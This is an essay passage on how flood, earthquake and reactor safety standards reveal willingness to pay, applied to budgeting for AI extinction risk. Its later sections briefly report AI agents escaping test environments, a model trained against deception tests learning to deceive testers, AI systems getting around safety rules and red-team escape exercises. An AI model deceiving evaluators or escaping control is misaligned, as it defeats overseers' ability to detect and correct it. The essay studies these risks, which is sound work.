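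| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | First draft of the NRC's safety goals, 1980 | A 1975 study had found that small leaks were a major danger |
| Armenian earthquake, December 1988 | American maps of 2,475-year shaking, 1997 | Large earthquakes had struck near Memphis in 1811 and 1812 |
| Christchurch earthquake, February 2011 | Higher design shaking for the city, and a law on old buildings in 2016 | The fault was unknown, but the weakness of old brick buildings was not |
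| Fukushima, March 2011 | American orders on vents, March 2012 | The plant's owner had calculated a 15.7-meter tsunami in 2008 |

In most of these cases, somebody already had the relevant knowledge. The Dutch flood is a good test because the figures survive. Van Dantzig's colleagues fitted a line to the tide records, and it gave the 1953 water level a yearly chance of about 1 in 270. The chance of at least one such flood in the 69 years of records was about 23%, so the flood was little evidence that the line was wrong. Yet the Delta Commission chose a design level about 20 times rarer than the 1 in 500 chosen by an earlier committee. A change in the estimated hazard can't explain most of that difference. The Dutch did learn from the flood how much death and damage a breach would cause, which is also knowledge, and van Dantzig's method was new.

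The Christchurch earthquake led to both kinds of change. The higher design shaking reflected new knowledge, because an unknown fault had ruptured next to the city. The 2016 law on old buildings is harder to explain that way, because parliament passed it after an official study of a similar policy had found benefits of less than 3 cents for each dollar spent. Ten years later, parliament voted unanimously to drop strengthening work that would have cost owners NZ$8.2 billion. Experts' estimates of the hazard had not fallen everywhere, since the newer national model moved Dunedin into a higher zone. Fading attention probably played a part in the vote, but so did ten years of experience with the cost of strengthening.

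A rule written soon after a disaster tends to overstate what the same people would pay in a calm period. If people have stopped imagining the loss, a rule written after a long calm may understate what they are willing to pay. This also distorts comparisons between fields, because lives will seem to be valued more highly in a field that has had a recent accident.

Defenders of revealed preference can point out that a disaster may correct years of neglect, in which case the later rule is the better guide to what a society is willing to pay. Some important rules also came in quiet periods. The American Society of Civil Engineers adopted its 1% collapse target in 2010 for technical reasons, and the Dutch standards of 2017 came 64 years after the last big flood. Fear does not always change a standard, either. When the Dutch wrote their old flood standards into law in 1996, a year after the river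 evacuations, they kept the river standard that a committee had proposed in 1993.

The best evidence that a standard shows what a society is willing to pay may be that the Dutch kept the 1 in 10,000 standard for about six decades without a major flood. If they had adopted it in a panic, they had plenty of time to relax it, though a rule can also last because nobody gets around to changing it.

### Standards that outlive their inputs

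The Dutch kept their old system long after experts had found a better one. Slomp (2016), in *Implementing risk based flood defence standards*, dates the method of designing for a fixed water level to 1958. Between 1980 and 1990, engineers laid the groundwork for standards based on the probability of flooding. They then needed large trial projects to prove that the new approach was feasible, and software that both specialists and ordinary dike managers could use. The government gave up the old method and the legal standards of 1996 as its main policy tools only on January 1, 2017.

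Meanwhile, the country behind the dikes grew richer. At the growth rates Jan Tinbergen expected, the value behind them would have grown by a factor of 2.3 to 4.1 from 1960 to 2017. If 1 in 10,000 was the right standard in 1960 and the real cost of raising a dike had not changed, the right standard in 2017 under van Dantzig's formula would be between 1 in 23,000 and 1 in 41,000.

Someone who read the old standard as a new decision in 2016 would have underestimated what the Dutch were willing to pay, because they would have seemed to be refusing protection that had become two to four times better value. Inflation causes the same error when a rule states a sum of money. The NRC still uses its 1975 value of $1,000 per person-rem for some equipment, although American prices have risen about sixfold since then. Taken at face value, that figure implies that the NRC's willingness to pay has fallen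 by more than 80% in real terms.

Inertia can also push the estimate up. If new research shows that a hazard is less deadly than thought, the old rule stays too strict until somebody relaxes it. The Dutch ministry now believes this has happened on the Wadden Islands. In growing economies, though, the downward bias is probably more common, because the value of what a standard protects tends to rise.

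Keeping a rule is also a choice. Dikes last for decades and take years to plan, so changing a standard with every new estimate would waste money. Keeping a rule is convincing evidence of what a society is willing to pay when someone has recently reviewed the rule and could have changed it, as in the first review of the new Dutch standards. The NRC's proposal of July 2026 to drop ALARA shows that even an old principle can be reconsidered. The Dutch reviews before 2017 are weaker evidence, because every six years since 1996 dike managers had tested whether the dikes met the standards, not whether the standards were still right.

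### Standards that the dikes don't meet

Inferring a price from a standard also assumes that the structure provides the intended protection, which was often not the case in the Netherlands. Kind estimated, from calculations that engineers had completed for some areas, that floods were on average two to five times as likely as the legal standards suggested. One important reason was that engineers had underestimated how often dikes could fail through piping, in which water seeps under a dike and carries away sand until it opens a channel.

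Suppose floods in the coastal town are really two to five times as likely as its engineers believe, both before and after it builds the second barrier. The barrier then saves two to five times as many lives, and its net cost per life saved falls from $106 million to between $17 million and $51 million. Anyone who relied on the engineers' probabilities would therefore overstate what the town paid per life saved.

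But willingness to pay depends on what buyers think they are getting. Kind points out that most of the Dutch public, and the committees that had recently advised the government, thought the legal number was the highest tolerable chance of a flood. If the town believed that its second barrier cost $106 million per life and built it anyway, it was willing to pay that much, even though the barrier actually cost less per life. What a government does once it knows about the shortfall is the stronger test of its willingness to pay.

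*Landelijk beeld van de staat van de primaire waterkeringen* (2023), a report by the Dutch government's environment and transport inspectorate (ILT), gives the national results of the first assessment under the new standards, including the shortfall. It describes the dikes, dunes, dams and storm barriers as they were on December 31, 2022.

| Result | Share of the 237 segments |
|---|---|
| Comfortably meets the signal value | 3% |
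| Meets the signal value | 25% |
| Meets the legal limit but not the signal value | 10% |
| Fails the legal limit | 36% |
| Falls far short of the legal limit | 26% |

Only 38% of the segments met the legal limit. Most of the segments along the Meuse in Brabant and Gelderland were in the worst category. The government had spent heavily there to give the rivers more room, which lowers the water level but doesn't strengthen a dike with weak soil underneath. The dunes along the North Sea, which the government tops up with sand, met the standards almost everywhere.

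These results overstate the danger people face. A whole segment can fail the assessment because of one weak spot or a single lock, even if most of its length is sound. The new standards are partly stricter than the old ones and have a time horizon of 2050, so nobody expected all the dikes to pass in 2022. The assessment tools could not yet calculate precise probabilities, and ILT notes that dikes often turn out stronger when engineers refine the calculations.

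Engineers also have doubts about the estimated probabilities of flooding. ENW's *Oplegnotitie Analyse grote overstromingskansen* (2024) notes that by 2020 these estimates were many times higher than dike managers expected from experience. A rough calculation supports the managers. If each of the roughly 60 segments in the worst category had a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year, the country could expect a breach about every 20 months. High water strains many dikes at once, so the breaches would come in clusters, but decades without a major flood would still be very surprising.

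Even so, a lot of work remains, and there is not enough money for it. In its 2023 letter, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat reported that almost 2,000 of the country's 3,500 kilometers of primary flood defenses needed reinforcement by 2050, up from an earlier estimate of 1,500. The program for 2024 to 2035 covered 936 kilometers, including most of the urgent stretches.

| | Estimate of 2014 | Estimate of 2023 |
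|---|---|---|
| Length to reinforce | About 1,500 km | Almost 2,000 km |
| Total cost to 2050 | €8.5 billion to €13.8 billion (2013 prices) | €15.7 billion to €32.9 billion (2023 prices) |

The 2023 estimate averaged about €24 billion, or €12.1 million per kilometer. At €450 million a year, the State and the water boards would contribute about €12.6 billion between 2023 and 2050, enough for a little over 1,000 kilometers at that cost. Unless they raise the contribution or find cheaper methods, €24 billion of work would take 53 years, until around 2076. Even at the low estimate, the work would last until about 2058. The government's newer estimate of €14 billion to €23 billion narrows the gap, but even its low end exceeds €12.6 billion.

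The upward bias is most serious here. Parliament has enacted a level of safety for 2050, but the budget as it stood in 2023 would have paid for only about half the work, so a price inferred from the law overstates what the Dutch have so far agreed to spend. Defenders can answer that the deadline is still more than twenty years away and that managers are dealing with the worst dikes first. Some delay is also efficient, for the reasons Eijgenraam gave. Budgets in the 2030s will be better evidence of what the Dutch are willing to pay than the standards set in 2017.

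### Who decides and who pays

Revealed preference makes most sense when the same people choose, pay and benefit, but for many safety standards these are different people. The NRC decides what a reactor must have, while the owner and its customers pay for it. New Zealand's parliament passed the 2016 law on old buildings, but the owners had to pay for the work. Someone who spends other people's money may demand more safety than those people would buy for themselves, which raises the inferred price.

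Elections can lower a standard. Politicians pay for protection now, but the disaster it prevents may come long after they leave office, or never. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra's data cover almost all of the roughly 3,100 American counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they compared the vote for the president's party with disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness over the three years before the election. Preparedness included flood-control works, plans for hurricanes and earthquakes, and training. They allowed for each county's usual leanings and for national swings. They also allowed for the party's previous result, because counties that had supported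 the president's party received more relief.

Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the president's party's vote share in a county by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Only direct payments to individuals and businesses had this effect. Aid to local governments, for instance to clear debris, did not measurably increase support. Preparedness spending had no significant effect either, even for projects that began and ended within a single presidential term.

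Politicians spent accordingly, with the federal government averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. These are averages, so additional spending would probably have returned less, but they count only damage to property and crops. If an additional dollar would still have prevented more than a dollar of damage, more preparedness would have saved money before counting any lives. The low spending therefore can't show that Americans put a low value on life, because more preparedness would have been worth buying even if they had placed no value on saving lives.

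The finding about votes is less certain than it may appear. The preparedness budget was so small that a 1% increase would have cost only about $8 million over four years, compared with $122 million for relief. At the favorable end of the margin of error, the same method implies that an additional vote would cost about $11,000 in preparedness spending, which is less than it would cost in relief. The best estimate of preparedness spending's effect on votes is slightly below zero, so the data don't show that it wins votes, but they don't rule it out.

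Later research disputes the idea that voters don't care about prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Few changed their minds when given arguments for the other side. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

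Gilens and colleagues also cite earlier surveys with similar findings. In one, by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, the median respondent gave 48% of an imaginary $100 million to preparedness, a far larger share than the federal government gives. In another, state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

The two sets of results are compatible. The survey told people what each governor had spent, while real voters see relief checks on the news and seldom hear about a levee that held. Voters may want prevention but not reward it because they don't know who provided it. In that case, standards and budgets understate what the public would pay. As usual in surveys, nobody had to pay the higher taxes, so the results can't show how large the gap is.

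Referendums come closer to a real purchase, since the voters who approve the spending also repay it through their taxes. Gilens and colleagues found 11 measures on disaster preparedness that American state legislatures put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put to voters over a similar period. Texans, for example, approved $800 million for flood protection, and New Jersey's voters approved $400 million for dams and flood control. These results show that many voters will pay for protection when asked directly, but 11 votes are too few to show that prevention is more popular than other spending. Each vote was also on a whole package, so the results can't be used to work out a price per life.

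A few governments have also chosen a standard when the money would come from their own budget. The Dutch State agreed in 2011 to pay half the cost of reinforcing the dikes, and a year later it rejected a proposal to make the flood standards ten times stricter.

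## What the same standards would imply for spending on AI risk

Some writers on AI safety use these standards to set a limit on the acceptable probability of failure, and argue that an AI system that could kill everyone should be at least as unlikely to fail as a dike or a reactor. Others take the value of a statistical life (VSL) that governments use for safety rules and use it to calculate how much to spend on reducing the risk from AI.

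Turning a limit on risk into a budget requires knowing the cost of meeting it. The Dutch limit of 1 in 100,000 on a person's yearly risk is the same in Zutphen and eastern Zuid-Beveland, but meeting it costs much more in Zuid-Beveland, where the dikes are long and expensive.

### Russell's ceiling

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, proposed the best-known ceiling on the acceptable risk of extinction from AI. In late 2025 he told Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, that if a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year is acceptable, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow," which corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year.

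Russell has also used other numbers. In Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, he puts the acceptable risk of a meltdown at one in a million. According to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he attributed the one-in-ten-million figure to European rules at the February 2026 summit and said AI was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million." That larger factor seems to come from dividing a total chance of extinction, 10% or more, by a yearly limit. Spread over ten years, 10% is about 1% a year, which makes the factor ten times smaller.

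Regulators' limits on meltdowns are much looser than Russell's starting figure of 1 in 10 million. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives the American limit on core damage as 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Its figure for France has a misprint but is evidently 1 in 100,000. Russell's figure is therefore 1,000 times stricter than the American limit and 100 times stricter than the French one.

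If we start from the American limit and keep Russell's next step, which requires extinction to be 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown, the ceiling is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 million. Other standards give very different ceilings. If an event kills everyone, each person's risk of dying from it equals the probability of the event, so limits on individual risk apply directly.

| Standard | How it extends to extinction | Yearly ceiling |
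|---|---|---|
| HSE's upper limit for the public | Individual risk | 1 in 10,000 |
| Dutch flood limit | Individual risk | 1 in 100,000 |
| American core damage limit | 10 to 100 times stricter | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| Bureau of Reclamation, dams | No tightening above 1,000 deaths | 1 in 1 million |
| Russell's figure for meltdowns | 10 to 100 times stricter | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |
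| USACE's line for dams | Probability times deaths stays at 0.001 | 1 in 8 trillion |

The maximum acceptable risk varies by a factor of hundreds of millions between standards. But a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years would be a hundred times the limit under even the loosest standard. If the risk is that high, Russell's conclusion still holds after correcting his starting figure.

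He wants governments to make meeting the ceiling a condition for release. In September 2026 he compared it to a barrier across a track, which a company may cross only after showing that its system has the necessary safety properties (NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*). A company can meet such a ceiling without spending anything on safety research if it doesn't release the system, but people then lose the benefit of having it.

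The ceiling also requires someone to estimate the risk. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system before they release one, following the example of the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered the chance that the first nuclear test in 1945 would ignite the atmosphere. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Tegmark calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He hopes that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for global safety rules. Agreement looks distant when his estimate is 90% and Russell's multiples imply 0.1% a year, though the two figures don't measure exactly the same thing.

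### Thresholds for AI companies

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which require safety measures once a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts these with American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold sets no such limit on the probability of harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that threshold wording like "meaningful uplift" is also too imprecise to enforce consistently.

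Many developers also count only the risk a new model adds to a baseline, which may be a competitor's model. If each company adds a little risk to the previous company's baseline, the total can grow without any company crossing a threshold.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) proposes starting with a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Analysts would then model how a capability could lead to that harm and set the capability threshold where the risk would exceed the limit.

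Suppose a regulator lets a model add at most one expected death a year from biological attacks. Suppose also that ten groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 10,000 people, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. A model that doubles their chances adds 0.001 successful attacks a year, or 10 expected deaths. The company would have to block at least 90% of that help before releasing the model.

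Setting the limit beforehand makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets companies treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently. But past incidents provide little data, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. The NRC took a similar view of its safety goals in 1990.

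*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also proposes limits on expected harm, separating the harm AI adds from the harm that would happen anyway. It finds the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number. Nobody has reliable values for the inputs in the example above.

Experts also disagree about who should choose the limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which 51% to 78% of experts wanted third parties to set it. As of April 2026, no major jurisdiction had decided on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026).

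A risk ceiling may also conflict with a deadline for finishing the system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that wants to promise both but doesn't know how productive its safety work will be. If that work could turn out very unproductive, no policy can guarantee both. With evidence that productivity is at least the paper's central estimate, the developer can keep both promises by giving up 4.1% of the value of five years of AI services. With weaker evidence, it must give up 13%.

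### What removing the risk would be worth

A budget starts from what people would pay to avoid the deaths. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that kills all 340 million Americans. At a VSL of $10 million, removing that risk is worth up to

340 million × 1/10,000 × $10 million = $340 billion a year.

This is $1,000 per American, or about 1.2% of GDP. If the event would kill one million people, removing the same 1 in 10,000 chance is worth only $1 billion a year. Using the Transportation Department's current value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, would raise the two sums to about $480 billion and $1.4 billion.

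| Yearly chance removed | Event that kills one million | Event that kills every American |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $3.4 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $340 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 million | $3.4 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | $100,000 | $34 million |

These amounts are the most the country should pay to remove the whole risk, and halving the risk is worth half as much. They leave out property and the lives of people in other countries.

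The table shows how a ceiling on risk can require more spending than a cost-benefit budget allows. Cutting the yearly chance of everyone's death from 1 in 1 million to Russell's ceiling of 1 in 100 million is worth about $3.4 billion a year. The ceiling would require the cut even if it cost $100 billion a year, or about $300 million per life saved, which is close to the $325 million at which the NRC turned down filters for reactor vents.

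Another way to set a budget is to match the share of GDP that a country already spends on preventing a rare catastrophe. The Dutch State and the water boards spend €450 million a year on reinforcing dikes, about 0.04% of a GDP of a little over €1 trillion. The same share of American GDP is about $12 billion a year. Completing all the reinforcement the Dutch need by 2050 would take about twice as much each year, equivalent to $23 billion in the United States. Both figures leave out other flood spending, such as routine maintenance.

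The Dutch share is a weak guide to AI because it depends on the price of dikes. If raising a dike cost half as much, the Dutch could buy the same safety for less, without caring any less about floods. Their method transfers better than their budget. They look for the point where another euro of protection prevents one euro of expected loss. If every tenfold cut in the yearly risk costs the same amount C, that point is

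best yearly probability = C/(V ln 10),

where V is the total loss if the event happens. For the death of every American, V is $3.4 quadrillion. If each tenfold cut costs $10 billion a year, the best probability is about 1 in 780,000. For $100 billion, it is 1 in 78,000. Russell's 1 in 100 million would be the best choice only if a tenfold cut cost about $78 million a year.

The budget then depends surprisingly little on the initial risk. If each tenfold cut in risk costs $10 billion, a country that starts from a risk of 1 in 10,000 should spend about $19 billion a year, and one that starts from 1 in 100 should spend about $39 billion. This assumes that every tenfold cut costs the same, which may be badly wrong for AI.

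### Jones's model

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses a fuller model to work out a budget. He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, though Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount to give up.

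In the model, a typical person divides an income y between consumption and an amount x that reduces the risk from AI. The danger arrives once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The chance of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the chance if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. The person should keep spending until the enjoyment lost from one more dollar equals the value of the extra chance of survival:

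u′(y − x) = −δ′(x)βV,

where u′ is the value of an extra dollar of consumption, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts the future. V includes nothing for future generations.

Nobody knows most of these quantities, so Jones chose a baseline and then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn evenly from a range.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction without spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
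| Share of that chance that spending could remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Part of the removable share that one year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

The best budget in the baseline is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Halving either the initial risk or the value of a life reduces it to 8.3%. The average across the simulations is 8.1%, and the next table compares the simulations with two variations.

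| | Main simulations | Counting a future population as large as today's | Initial risk of 0% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best budget, share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Simulations that justify at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |
| Simulations that justify no spending | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |

The best budget is zero when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. The 65.1% figure depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that a 1% budget is justified.

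The model appears to have a more serious problem with its units, because it seems to compare ten years of spending with the enjoyment lost in only one year. The baseline plan costs about 1.6 years of GDP in total, or about $134,000 per American with GDP at about $85,000 per person. It cuts the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 to each American at $10 million per life. Correcting the units would make the spending ten times as costly, and the best budget would then be zero in the baseline and in most of the main simulations.

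The results still hold for a risk ten times as large. With the correction, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP for a 10% chance of extinction and 8.3% for a 5% chance. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The case for spending at least 1% of GDP therefore seems to depend on the researchers' estimates rather than the 1% risk he presents as conservative. His baseline also ignores the possibility that AI will make future lives longer and richer, which would raise the value of surviving. The $15 million at the top of his simulated range does allow for some of those benefits.

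Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a related argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* As Jones summarizes their case, standard cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending on existential risk with no weight on future generations. Philosophers such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill emphasize the trillions of people who might live in the future, but Shulman and Thornley argue that a government doesn't need to count them. This matters politically because voters who disagree about what we owe to future people may still accept the VSL that their government uses for roads and dams.

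### How far the VSL can stretch

Analysts measure the VSL from people's choices about small risks, and it becomes unreliable when applied to large ones. Most Americans could pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. At the same rate, avoiding a 1% yearly risk would be worth $100,000 a year to each person, which is more than GDP per person. Most people could not pay that, so the figure no longer measures their willingness to pay.

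The objection is therefore weak for a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 but strong for the larger risks that some AI researchers fear. Jones partly accounts for it by assuming that each further dollar is harder to give up as consumption falls. The VSL may also be too low for extinction, because it is based on deaths that leave the victim's family and society in place.

Estimates of the risk vary so widely that they can justify almost any budget. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill others. On Russell's panel in New Delhi, Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne called the risks serious but did not expect catastrophe within five years. A yearly risk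 of 1 in 1 million would justify at most $3.4 billion a year, a hundredth of what a risk of 1 in 10,000 would justify.

People who agree about the risk may still disagree about how much spending would reduce it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers is unsure how worried to be, but he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. About 340,000 of those would be American, worth $3.4 trillion at a value of $10 million per statistical life. Engineers can calculate how much a higher dike reduces the chance of a flood, but no one can check whether a research program has reduced the chance of extinction by 0.1%.

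### Comparing the budgets with actual spending

Jones concludes that society is very likely investing too little in reducing AI risk, but he doesn't estimate how much it spends now. That amount depends heavily on what counts as safety work. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may reduce the risk of disaster, but it also makes the product easier to sell. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that safety research can be hard to tell apart from research that makes AI more capable. A broad definition could include much of what AI companies spend on ordinary product development, while a narrow one would leave out work that reduces the risk.

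Spending $1 billion a year, for example, would take about 0.003% of American GDP. That is a twelfth of the sum based on Dutch dike reinforcement and less than 1/250 of a budget set at 1% of GDP. The spending would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of an event that would kill all Americans by about 1 in 3.4 million. If the worst plausible event would kill one million people, the spending would have to reduce its yearly chance by 1 in 10,000.

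## How AI catastrophe differs from floods, earthquakes and reactor accidents

The method van Dantzig used for dikes can also be used to budget for AI risk. But van Dantzig had tide records, a price for each meter of dike, and a government that would pay to protect its own citizens, and he could count on the country to rebuild after a flood. People budgeting for AI risk have none of these advantages, although engineers have sometimes worked without one or another of them.

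### No record of past disasters

MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, points out that there are no past cases of humanity building a superintelligent machine. Without past cases, analysts cannot calculate the yearly probability of a catastrophe, which is the first number they need.

In a cost-benefit analysis, this uncertainty tends to raise the budget. Suppose half of experts put the yearly chance that AI kills every American at 1 in 1,000, and the other half put it at 1 in a million. The average is about 1 in 2,000, so at $10 million per life, removing the risk is worth $1.7 trillion a year. Nearly all of that comes from the higher estimate. A regulator that waits for evidence before acting would instead spend very little.

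Engineers have set standards without an accident record before. The first reactor risk study came out when there had been very few reactor accidents, and dam regulators used the probable maximum flood without giving it a probability. But the reactor analysts had some data on how often equipment failed, and the hydrologists had a catalog of great storms. AI researchers mostly have test scores. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) points out that such scores measure what a model can do, which is only one input to an estimate of risk.

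Touzet and colleagues propose filling the gaps with structured expert judgment. In one study they describe, Murray (2025) showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that an AI model could solve. The experts then estimated the probability that attackers with such a model would complete one step of an attack. Analysts can put these estimates into an event tree, as they do for reactors.

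AI companies are also starting to accumulate incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model built for long tasks had failed in ways its tests had not captured. Suppose agents escape from their test environments ten times a year, and one escape in ten goes unnoticed for a week. Researchers could establish both numbers from incident reports, but they could not tell from those reports whether the chance that an unnoticed escape leads to catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

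### Safety work with an unknown effect

At Hook of Holland, raising the dike by 75 centimeters makes a flood ten times rarer. For AI, the equivalent figures are guesses. In an essay for MIRI, an engineer very roughly estimates that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk of extinction by a factor of 10 to 100. A massive investment in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, might cut it by another factor of ten. If the risk starts at 5%, the two measures together would leave at best a 1 in 20,000 chance of extinction. That is still about 17 times the 3 in a million risk at which Arthur Compton decided he would leave the atomic bomb project. The essay doesn't estimate the cost of either measure, so it gives no cost per life saved.

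Some safety measures do have a known cost. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models adds about 20% to the computing power they use. If that computing costs $1 billion a year before monitoring, the monitoring costs another $200 million. At $10 million per life, it must save 20 expected lives a year to be worth it. For an event that would kill every American, cutting the yearly chance by 1 in 17 million would be enough. The monitoring may reduce the risk by far more than that, but nobody can measure the reduction.

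When the possible loss is this large, almost any safety measure looks justified, including useless ones and some that could increase the risk. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, like a flat tire, from hidden ones, like a flat spare that goes unnoticed until the driver needs it. Training a model to pass tests for deception may cause a hidden failure by teaching it to deceive the testers better, so that its test results improve even as it becomes more dangerous.

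One response is to pay for better information first. A $100 million experiment is worth its cost if it has more than a 1% chance of showing that a planned $10 billion program is useless, which would save the $10 billion. Regulators have also made decisions with poor estimates of effectiveness, as the NRC did with reactor filters.

### A loss nobody can repair

Van Dantzig's formula counts the same expected loss every year forever, which makes sense only if the Dutch repair the dikes and restore the polder soon after each flood. That assumption fails for an AI catastrophe that causes human extinction, because nobody would be left to rebuild.

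If a disaster stops all American production for a year, the loss is about $29 trillion. If production never resumes, the loss at a reduced interest rate of 2% is 50 times as large, or about $1.45 quadrillion, before counting the value of the lives themselves. Permanence therefore raises the amount worth spending on prevention. But extinction can happen only once, so adding up the expected yearly losses forever overstates the total. At the same interest rate, the overstatement is 0.5% if the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000, and 50% if it is 1 in 100.

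Survivors can also learn from a disaster, as Dutch engineers and nuclear regulators did. All the learning about how to prevent extinction has to happen beforehand, so money spent before the first major accident is worth more than in other fields.

But many AI disasters would leave most people alive, and smaller failures may give warning. Tech Policy Press's *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* argues that safety engineering has always advanced step by step, and that decades of learning from failures turned early aircraft inspections into today's strict airworthiness rules. AI developers could learn the same way if small failures come first and have the same causes as large ones.

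### Attackers and AI systems that adapt

Unlike storm surges, computer attackers look for the weakest part of a defense and learn from each failure. Touzet and colleagues warn that treating their attempts as independent events can greatly understate the risk. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a safeguard on the first attempt and makes 100 attempts. If that chance stays the same for every attempt, the probability of at least one success is about 10%. If the attacker learns enough from each failure to multiply the chance by 1.05 on the next attempt, the probability of at least one success is 93%.

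AI systems can also find ways around safety rules, and developers may respond to better safeguards by giving their systems more access. A fixed defense therefore protects less over time, and its cost per life saved rises. Developers have to spend less on defenses they can't update and more on ongoing monitoring, testing and repairs.

Other fields already deal with intelligent opponents. Cybersecurity analysts work through an attack from the attacker's point of view, and insurers want the risk expressed in money. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research systems. These methods help only partly, because attackers adapt so quickly that risk models built on past data soon become obsolete.

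### Danger concentrated in a few years

Engineers usually express risk per year, assuming that next year will be much like this one. The danger from AI may instead be concentrated in the years when companies first build systems more capable than people. A total risk of 5% is about 1 in 1,000 a year if spread over 50 years, and about 1 in 100 a year if spread over five.

Early spending is more valuable when the risk is concentrated in the next few years. At a discount rate of 3.5%, removing the 5% risk is worth nearly twice as much today if the danger falls in the next five years as if it is spread over 50. Waiting is also more dangerous. The Dutch can postpone work on a dike until the expected loss justifies it, but a safety program that takes ten years to produce results would be too late for a danger that arrives in five.

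Engineers have also dealt with hazards concentrated in particular periods or events. A dam's dangerous period is the first filling of its reservoir, which is when Teton Dam failed. NASA sets a limit for each mission and accepts up to a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew. A regulator could likewise set a limit for each large AI training run, but would need to know how many runs to expect. At 1 in 10,000 per run, 100 runs a year would add up to a risk of about 1% a year. The danger may continue after the first powerful systems arrive, in which case a yearly limit would be appropriate again.

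### Who pays and who is protected

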